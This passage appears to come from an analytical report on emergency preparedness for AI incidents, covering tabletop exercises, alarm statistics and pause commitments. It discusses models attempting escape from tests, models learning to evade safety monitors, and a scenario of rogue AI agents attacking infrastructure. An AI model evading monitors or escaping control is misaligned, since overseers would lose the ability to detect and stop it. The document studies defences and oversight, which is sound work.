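5. If it seems likely to work, the commander orders it. If not, the commander adapts it or considers the next most usual response.
6. If events don't go as expected, the commander reassesses the situation.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The commander imagined fitting the standard harness and realised that turning her over would endanger her and the crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, then chose a belt that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders. He decided in less than a minute, but the belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. Considering options one at a time and taking the first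 that seems good enough is fast, but that option may not be the best.

In another fire, a crew leader sprayed water on what looked like the source and nothing changed. The house was very hot but oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The fire was in the basement. He noticed something was wrong because experience had taught him what to expect.

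The officers in the study described their own thinking from memory, sometimes years later, and the researchers had to infer many of the decision points. The researchers had no comparison group of beginners and did not assess whether the decisions were correct. The study is good evidence that experts can decide without comparing options, but weaker evidence that they decide well.

### When nobody has seen the danger before

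One of the fires resembles an AI crisis more closely. An oil tank ruptured and ignited at a rural pumping station, and fire departments from six small towns responded, none of which had fought anything like it. Masks worn against the cold made it hard to see who was in charge. The chiefs argued over what to do for two days and spent the third only planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had experience of fires that size and saw at once what was needed.

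In 2009 Klein wrote a joint paper with Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of expert intuition. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when situations follow regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Neither condition yet holds for AI incidents. Simulations could supply some of the practice by letting an engineer work through dozens of alerts, some of them false, and learn after each one whether cutting the connection was right. But the engineer would learn only the patterns that the simulations' designers had thought of.

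### The takeoff briefing

Airline pilots combine practice with a decision made in advance. Before each takeoff they work out a speed called *V1*, which depends on the plane's weight, the runway and the weather. Up to V1, they can still stop on the runway. Beyond it they might not, but the plane can take off safely even if one engine fails. The captain then tells the crew what would make them stop. The details vary by airline, but a typical briefing is:

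| Speed | Plan |
|---|---|
| Below 80 knots | Stop for almost any fault |
| 80 knots to V1 | Stop only for a serious danger, such as an engine failure or fire |
| Above V1 | Continue and deal with the fault in the air |

Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the plane is gaining 4 knots a second and an engine fails at 130 knots. The crew has two and a half seconds to begin stopping. Pilots who have practised this in a simulator can close the throttles and brake in that time, but they can't discuss whether to. If the engine fails at 138 knots, they have half a second, so they will probably pass V1 before anyone reacts and should continue the takeoff.

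Knowing the rule isn't enough. A US Federal Aviation Administration training guide from the early 1990s examined 74 cases in which airliners ran off the runway after the crew abandoned the takeoff. In more than half, the crew began to stop above V1, the speed beyond which the rule is to continue the takeoff.

The rule also assumes that the plane can fly. In March 2017 a charter jet near Detroit passed V1 normally, but its nose didn't rise when the captain pulled back on the controls, because wind had damaged part of the tail while the plane was parked. The captain stopped despite the rule. The jet ran off the end of the runway, and all 116 people on board survived. The captain still had to use judgement, but the briefing had narrowed the decision to whether the plane could fly.

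AI companies could copy the briefing that pilots hold before takeoff, even though they can't calculate an equivalent of V1, the speed above which pilots no longer abort. Before a risky test, the team leader could state which alerts will stop it and who will stop it. Stopping an internal test does little harm, as with stopping a slow-moving plane, so almost any unexplained alert should be enough reason to stop.

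### Scarry's case for practised procedures

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues that a good procedure lets people in a crisis use thinking that was done earlier. She therefore rejects the choice between thinking and acting that governments often present when they claim that an emergency leaves no time for thought and the public should let its leaders act. Someone who gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) still has to notice that the person isn't breathing, but doesn't have to work out how to keep blood moving. Researchers have already done that, and the rescuer has learned and practised the steps.

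Scarry's other examples are agreements between rural Canadian communities to help one another, Switzerland's system of shelters for its whole population, and the constitutional rule that the US Congress must declare war. She cares about who does the early thinking as well as when, so a list of nuclear strikes that officers prepared in secret for one president would not satisfy her, even though it was also thought out in advance.

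Rehearsal can help even with a new threat if the procedure doesn't depend on the details of the danger. Scarry's examples differ in this respect. CPR works because hearts stop in similar ways, and a procedure that specific may lead people to think about an unfamiliar crisis in the wrong way. A mutual aid agreement settles only who will help whom, so it can work in a fire, a flood or something nobody has imagined. The departments at the pumping station could not have practised for that exact fire, but they could have agreed beforehand who would be in command. AI planners could similarly practise reaching the right people, checking a doubtful report and handing over control, even if they can't predict what the model will do.

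### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task.) In each "Day After" exercise, players spend two hours discussing a crisis that develops over two rounds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as senior American officials at a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president.

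In the first round, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

About 50 people took part. About 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups had only officials, and nine of the twelve players in another group were junior analysts.

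The players struggled most to work out who had launched the attack. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an escaped AI was responsible, and they could hardly do both. They also didn't know which systems to shut down first, or whether the government could shut them down. Two groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

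The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear reactors, these steps can be taken before anyone knows the cause. A government could prepare and practise such steps first.

Three of the players' wishes stood out: critical infrastructure with secure communications and backups, a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace an attack, and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Only the plan is a prepared decision, since the other two are abilities that someone would have to build beforehand.

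This exercise was better at exposing gaps than at training players. One two-hour session without preparation doesn't give a player anything like a fire commander's experience. The scenario also hid the attacker's identity, so the players' requests for better attribution are unsurprising. Those requests are informed but untested opinions about what would help.

### Exercises in 2026

Later exercises support a similar conclusion. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

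RAND Europe developed another exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, and ran it with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals exploit a fictional AI model whose developer has the government's backing. In the second round, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solves the problem. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on the developer's own account of the risks, and found international negotiations too slow.

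Members of the US House of Representatives also took part in a war game in July 2026, in which they considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In October the British government announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It expects that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

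AI companies are also preparing for a catastrophe, partly by planning for its political consequences. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for how the public and politicians would react, with a focus mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. Planning for congressional hearings may be sensible, but it won't help an engineer stop a model in an emergency.

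### Three warnings before real disasters

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leaders often foresee the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for its hardest possible forms. Three well-known exercises did confront officials with very hard cases, but the weaknesses they exposed remained when the real events came.

In July 2004, officials from about 50 organisations spent five days planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They knew that many residents had no car, but did not finish a plan for transporting them. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later and stranded tens of thousands of people. Responders still used parts of the exercise's draft plans for search and rescue and medical care.

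In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's response to an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and identified problems in areas such as social care. The National Audit Office found that by June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with only 8 of the report's 22 lessons. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had drawn staff away from the work. Because Cygnus simulated influenza, it also gave officials little practice with mass testing or lockdowns.

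Crimson Contagion, a series of American exercises from January to August 2019, simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Officials were confused about which federal agency was in charge, and the country could not produce enough protective equipment and other medical supplies. Both problems recurred when COVID-19 reached the United States about five months after the last exercise.

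Five months was too short to build factories but long enough to settle who was in charge, and Britain had more than three years. An exercise only produces a list of problems, and fixing them takes money and authority. Repairs that need little money, like the common reopening procedure that American stock exchanges agreed on after a 2019 test, are more likely to happen. These three cases may also make exercises look less useful than they are, because an exercise that leads to a successful repair attracts little attention.

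### Whether practice improves the response

Most of the research comes from health care. In 2004 Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for disasters with many casualties. Drills helped staff learn procedures and revealed problems, but the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed health emergency exercises and found that participants usually reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards. But confidence is a poor measure of performance, and few studies followed participants into a real emergency.

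Some of the best evidence that rehearsal helps comes from shoulder dystocia, a birth emergency in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head has emerged and staff have only minutes to free it. A hospital in Bristol, England, made its maternity staff practise on a mannequin every year. Tim Draycott and colleagues found that the share of babies injured in these emergencies fell from 9.3% before the training began to 2.3% afterwards, though other changes at the hospital could have contributed. A later randomised trial of the wider training programme in 12 Scottish maternity units found no clear overall reduction in the number of babies born in poor condition, so the benefit may depend on how well each hospital carries out the training.

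The Bristol staff practised a known emergency with a known solution, so their case is much closer to the takeoff briefing than to the robot insurgency. An AI company could expect similar gains from drilling a specific task, such as disconnecting a server within five minutes. There is no comparable evidence that discussing an imaginary AI crisis helps a cabinet handle a real one.

RAND could begin to fill this gap. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the robot insurgency exercise with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or with better-protected infrastructure. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without these advantages and timed their decisions, it could learn which ones help.

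## False alarms and responses that fire by mistake

Practice helps people respond quickly, but a quick response can do harm when the alarm is wrong. A *false alarm* is a trigger that goes off when there is no danger. It can cause a *misfire*, which is a prepared response that people or software shouldn't have carried out, or one that does harm its planners didn't intend. A response can misfire even after a correct alarm. For example, China's 2016 trading halts followed real falls in share prices, but they hurried investors into selling.

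### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Suppose an AI company runs 10,000 tests a year, and in 10 of them the model tries to escape. Its monitoring detects 99% of these attempts and raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless tests.

| | Real escape attempts | Harmless tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 10 | 9,990 |
| Alarms | 9.9 | 99.9 |

Of about 110 alarms, only 9.9 are real, which is 9%. The monitoring is right 99% of the time, yet ten alarms in eleven are false, because there are so many more harmless tests than dangerous ones. This is an example of Bayes' rule:

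**chance that an alarm is real = b × s ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]**

Here *b* is the share of tests that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous tests that set off the alarm, and *f* is the share of harmless tests that also set it off. If escape attempts were 100 times rarer, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

A second monitoring system helps a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. Both would then go off together for an average of 9.8 real attempts and one harmless test a year, so 91% of double alarms would be real. The second system helps much less if a single fault can cause errors in both.

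American missile warning officers faced a similar imbalance. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts 78 conferences in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America and 69 more in the first half of 1980. None of the 147 concerned an actual attack.

### How likely the danger must be before acting pays

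An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on if the response causes little loss. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the loss from responding to a false alarm, and *M* the net loss from failing to respond to a real one. *M* is the harm that the response would have prevented, minus the loss that the response itself would have caused.

Acting costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the money is wasted only if the alarm is false. Waiting costs p × M on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

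**p > C ÷ (C + M)**

With invented costs, the threshold for a cheap pause is very different from the one for a costly shutdown:

| | Pausing one internal test | Shutting down a public AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (C) | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Cost of a miss (M) | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Act if the chance of danger is above | 0.4% | 16.7% |
| After one alarm (9%) | Pause | Keep it running |
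| After two independent alarms (91%) | Pause | Shut it down |

The company would pause about 100 harmless tests a year, at a cost of $2 million, and prevent almost $50 million of harm.

The result for the shutdown depends heavily on M, the cost of a miss, which nobody can estimate well for a catastrophe. If M is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and every alarm would justify a shutdown. The service would then go down about twice a week, so no hospital could rely on it. The formula also assumes that people must choose immediately, but a cheap pause can give them time to check the alarm first.

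### Four nuclear false alarms

A mistaken nuclear launch would do so much harm that a president would need to be almost certain of an attack before ordering a launch. Launching on warning leaves only minutes to reach that certainty. The time limits in the table come from the National Security Archive for the American cases, Chatham House for the 1983 case and the US military's European Command for the 1995 case.

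| Date | What the warning system showed | Time limit | Evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack | 3–7 minutes for the president to decide | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | 3–7 minutes for the president to decide | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
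| 26 September 1983 | 5 missiles from the United States | 8–15 minutes for checks | No radar confirmation, and too few missiles for a first strike |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile | Reportedly 10 minutes for the president to decide | The rocket was flying away from Russia |

In 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. In the official account, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and had judged the warning false in under six minutes. But according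 to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the 1980 alarm. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them a message formatted as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. Bomber crews boarded their planes and started the engines, although NORAD's sensors showed nothing. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

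One of these alarms almost reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. A minute before he planned to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the 3 a.m. call better, since Forden reports that the 1979 alarm started shortly before 9 a.m.

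In 1983 the Soviet Union had only just put its warning satellites into service. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably set off a false alarm in one of them, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw five launches on his console, rated at the highest reliability level. He couldn't confirm them visually because of the weather, and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that he was covering for a sick colleague and had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer.

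Norway had told Russia about its 1995 research rocket a month in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects very different assessments of the incident. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig rates it 3 out of 10 and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day.

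### Whether the safeguards worked or luck did

American officials thought these incidents showed that the safeguards worked. Brown told Carter that the events of 1979 were reassuring overall, because people had overridden a computer mistake. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in 1980 "the total system worked properly". They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, which fits the threshold calculation because crews can switch the engines off again.

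Sagan's *Limits of Safety*, a 1993 study based on formerly classified records, challenges this optimism. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Sagan also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault. The dates give this view some support. After the 1979 alarm, the Pentagon built a separate facility for training and testing, and the next false alarm came seven months later from a different fault.

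The good outcomes don't settle the dispute, because even if each of the four alarms had carried a 20% chance of a mistaken launch, there would still have been a 41% chance of all four ending safely.

In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, officers could compare the display with the satellites and radars, so they didn't need unusual insight to see that something was wrong. Much more depended on Petrov's judgement, but his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders normally planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. So a single mistake probably wouldn't have started a war in any of these cases. The safeguards might have been weaker in a crisis, when people expect an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tensions at the time.

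Two of the repairs made after June 1980 would also suit an AI company. NORAD changed its test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and bomber command told its duty officers to check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting crews. A company that regularly tests its shutdown system should make sure that a corrupted test message can't become a shutdown order.

### Why trains can stop automatically

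An earthquake's weaker first waves travel faster than the destructive ones, so sensors near the source can send a warning before the strong shaking arrives. The warning often comes only seconds ahead, which is too little time for anyone to confirm it, so Japan's bullet trains brake automatically.

Suppose a train travelling at 300 km/h gets 15 seconds' warning of an earthquake and loses 3.6 km/h every second while braking. It will still be moving at 246 km/h when the shaking arrives, but with a third less energy, so a derailment would be less destructive. If no earthquake follows, the passengers arrive a few minutes late. That delay is tiny compared with the harm from a missed earthquake, so the railway can accept many false alarms.

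America's ShakeAlert system sends warnings to the public as well as to railways. On 4 December 2025 it warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS quickly cancelled it. The alert reached people hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area and confused emergency managers, according to a letter from Rep. Kevin Mullin and other members of Congress (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of issues, based on a preliminary analysis.

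At least four seismic stations had reported ground motion, according to KQED. So agreement between several sensors of the same type didn't prevent the mistake. In 1979 and 1980, the officers could check against sensors of different types.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency had been running an exercise, and the employee who sent the alert believed the attack was real. The software required confirmation only from that same employee.

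The agency learned from the US military within about three minutes that there was no missile. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20 but didn't send one to people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea would have landed after roughly 20 minutes, which means many people were still sheltering well past that point.

After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, the Federal Communications Commission found that the state's emergency management agency had no prepared message for cancelling a false alert. Staff had to work out the wording and the procedure while residents panicked. The agency later required two people to send an alert and wrote a cancellation message in advance. A company that prepares an AI shutdown should also decide beforehand who can cancel it, how to tell customers and how to restore the service.

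### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Early in 1976, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed related to the virus behind the pandemic of 1918. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and clinics began giving injections on 1 October.

By then, nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix, but the programme went ahead. It vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks against a pandemic that never came. The government suspended it on 16 December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later reviews estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total.

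Ford's advisers had good reason to start early, because manufacturers need months to make a vaccine and would have been too late if they had waited for a second outbreak. But only manufacturing was urgent. In their 1978 study of the affair, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the government for deciding in March both to make and to use the vaccine, without planning to reconsider. It could have stockpiled the doses and decided in the autumn whether to inject them.

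The chance of a pandemic fell every month that the virus did not reappear, while the risk of side effects stayed the same. A prepared response that takes months to carry out therefore needs set dates for officials to check whether the danger is still likely enough to justify continuing.

### Whether people ignore the next alarm

False alarms may also make people slower to respond to real ones (the cry-wolf effect). In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. An engineer who did the same with alarms that are real 9% of the time, and who couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, would miss about nine in ten real escape attempts.

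Christopher Bonafide and colleagues studied video recordings of nurses at an American children's hospital and reported in 2015 that about 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly after a run of such alarms.

Research on the public is less consistent. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed 12–29% more people where the local rate of false warnings was substantially higher. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, which may be why the false ones had little effect.

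The effect is probably stronger for engineers who monitor AI models, who hear alarms constantly and soon learn how often they are false, than for a cabinet that receives one warning a year. This is another reason to automate a pause that causes little disruption, since repeated false alarms don't make software less likely to respond.

### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of unrelated events can also look like one attack. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration had technical failures within about a week in November 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration's failure stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or deliberate, but *Are AI-driven outages the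 new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports a spree of panic buying.

Outages cluster by chance more often than people expect. If 100 large organisations each have one serious outage a year at random times, five or more will fall in the same week about twice a year. The November outages were unusually severe, so this calculation doesn't prove they were a coincidence. Some may also have had a common cause that wasn't an attack. For example, AI tools are finding many new security flaws, and rushed fixes can cause outages.

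A government that had decided beforehand to disconnect the most capable AI models whenever several essential services failed in one week would have disconnected them in November. If any of the affected organisations relied on those models for repairs, the outages would have lasted longer. A better plan would use such a cluster of failures as a readiness trigger, which starts an investigation but disconnects nothing. Investigators would still have to examine each case separately. An updated version of the article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) adds that a real cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system in November.

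### Triggers that an adversary controls

The calculations so far treat false alarms as accidents. But a company that would gain from a competitor's shutdown has a reason to cause a false alarm deliberately, for example by sending traffic that looks like an escaping model. The false alarm rate then depends on what that company wants, so past records no longer predict it.

A rival can also cause false alarms to hide a real attack. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and held exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel partly mobilised that spring, at considerable cost, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israeli intelligence thought war unlikely until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry about missile warning when they asked whether officers could handle a real attack that followed stray false data.

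The best protection against fake alarms is to keep the automatic response small. A rival gains little from a fake alarm that only pauses an internal test for twelve hours. Shutting down a public service should require evidence from a source the rival would find hard to tamper with, such as the data centre's own records.

The opposite problem arises when the monitored AI system can suppress the alarm. If the monitoring in the first example catches 99% of escape attempts, the chance that one occurred in a test without an alarm is about 1 in 100,000. If the model has learned to evade the monitoring half the time, that chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, which is only half the risk estimated before checking the monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors, so the concern is more than theoretical.

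A company can measure how often its alarm misses escape attempts by instructing a model to stage hidden attempts and counting how many set off the alarm. It can also monitor signs that the model can't easily alter, such as network traffic recorded by separate equipment. If the staged attempts often go undetected, the company should stop treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety and limit what the model can reach during tests.

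## Whether commitments made in advance hold in a crisis

Even when an alarm is correct, the people in charge may not respond as they promised. A company that promised to pause training may find, once its model crosses the threshold, that pausing would give a rival the lead. *Precommitment* means binding oneself now to an action one may later be tempted to avoid. It is difficult because whoever makes the promise can usually break it.

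### A threat that officials would rather not carry out

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, but once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the sensible choice. People know this, so they build despite the announcement. This problem is called *time inconsistency* because the best rule to announce is no longer the best one to carry out later.

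An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose it announces that it will switch off any highly capable model whose developer hasn't built adequate safeguards. With invented figures, society as a whole would lose:

| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| The company builds the safeguards | $2 billion (their cost) |
| The company doesn't, and the regulator lets the model run | $6 billion (expected harm) |
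| The company doesn't, and the regulator switches the model off | $10 billion (lost services) |

If the company believes the regulator's threat to shut the model down, it pays $2 billion for the safeguards, because a shutdown would cost it more. But if it skips them, shutting the model down would lose $10 billion and letting it run would lose $6 billion, so the regulator will let it run. The company foresees this and skips the safeguards. Society loses $6 billion instead of $2 billion, even though the regulator chose the better option left.

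Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. The problem still arises, because other people anticipate the decision. It is therefore most serious for rules meant to influence companies or rival governments. A plan to disconnect a malfunctioning model usually fails for simpler reasons, such as an executive's fear of being blamed for an outage.

### Why it is hard to bind oneself

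In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it won't retreat. Schelling later described a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine addicts. A doctor who was a patient there could write a letter to the medical licensing board confessing to drug use, and the clinic would post it if the doctor failed a drug test. This works because the clinic keeps the letter, so the doctor can't decide against sending it after failing the test.

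The philosopher Jon Elster took a similar example from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew have wax in their ears and are under orders to ignore his pleas. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more doubtful that this idea carries over to politics, because a society, unlike a person, has few outsiders to hand control to. People who write constitutions are also often trying to bind their opponents rather than themselves.

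An institution that writes its own rules usually has nobody else who can stop it from changing them. A majority in a legislature can repeal what an earlier majority passed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has some influence because it elects most of the board, but it cannot veto a change.

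### Three commitments that gave way

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set yearly targets for cutting the budget deficit to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, automatic spending cuts called a *sequester* would make up the difference. In 1987 Congress moved the final date to 1993. By the autumn of 1990, meeting that year's target would have meant cutting the affected programmes by roughly a third. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead negotiated a different budget and replaced the system of fixed targets. In 1993, when the deficit was supposed to reach zero, it was $255 billion.

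European Union countries had agreed to keep their deficits within 3% of national income, a rule that Germany had strongly supported. By 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit. The European Commission proposed moving them a step closer to fines but did not win enough votes among the national finance ministers, who suspended the procedure on 25 November. Some of the ministers who voted had reason to fear that their own countries would be next. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension the following July, but neither country paid a fine, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

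In the third case, officials had prepared a detailed plan but did not use it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Switzerland made its largest banks prepare for *resolution*, in which the authorities wipe out a failing bank's shareholders, turn some of its debt into new capital and keep its essential services running. The plan for Credit Suisse was ready in March 2023, when customers were pulling their money out of the bank. Over the weekend of 18–19 March, the government instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, using emergency law to bypass the shareholders' vote. Officials feared that resolution would spread panic through a financial system already shaken by bank failures in the United States.

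The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative to the merger. The merger may still have been the better choice. But nobody had ever put such a large international bank through resolution, and an untested plan is hard to choose when a buyer is available. The plan was still useful as a fallback in case the merger talks failed.

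### The budget cuts that few people wanted

In August 2011 Congress gave a committee from both parties until November to agree on reducing deficits by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts known as the sequester would fall on both defence and domestic spending. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant to both parties that neither would let them happen. The committee still failed to agree, and after a two-month postponement the cuts began on 1 March 2013, taking about $85 billion from that year's budget. Congress soon protected air traffic controllers from unpaid leave, and in December it eased the cuts for the next two years.

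The sequester took effect because stopping it required the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a replacement, and they disagreed about taxes. In the European case, by contrast, enforcement needed the votes of ministers who didn't want it, and the Swiss plan also depended on officials choosing to use it.

The cuts under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings were also automatic, so automation can't be the whole explanation. The size of the cuts probably mattered too. The 2013 cuts came to about 8% of the affected defence spending and 5% of the affected domestic spending, which politicians could tolerate more easily than a compromise. The cuts of a third threatened in 1990 would have been worse for both parties than a deal. Four cases are too few to establish a general law, but they suggest that an automatic six-month ban on AI training is more likely to be repealed than an automatic two-week pause.

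### What AI companies promised about pausing

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, said that its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (PC Gamer quotes the passage). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The changelog of the current version records how Anthropic relaxed parts of it:

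| Date | What Anthropic relaxed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three. If a model approached the ability to survive and copy itself unaided, Anthropic would test it further instead of automatically raising its safeguards. |
| March 2025 | It no longer had to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. |
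| May 2025 | Its stronger security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause whatever its rivals did. |
| July 2026 | It clarified that AI could greatly speed up research without meeting the AI research threshold, as long as overall progress did not accelerate. |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Not every revision loosened the policy. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2026 it introduced regular public risk reports and let its trust approve the outside experts who review them.

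Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, and only if the model could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors have good safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" pausing but has not committed to it. It may well face this situation in a fast takeoff with several companies only months apart.

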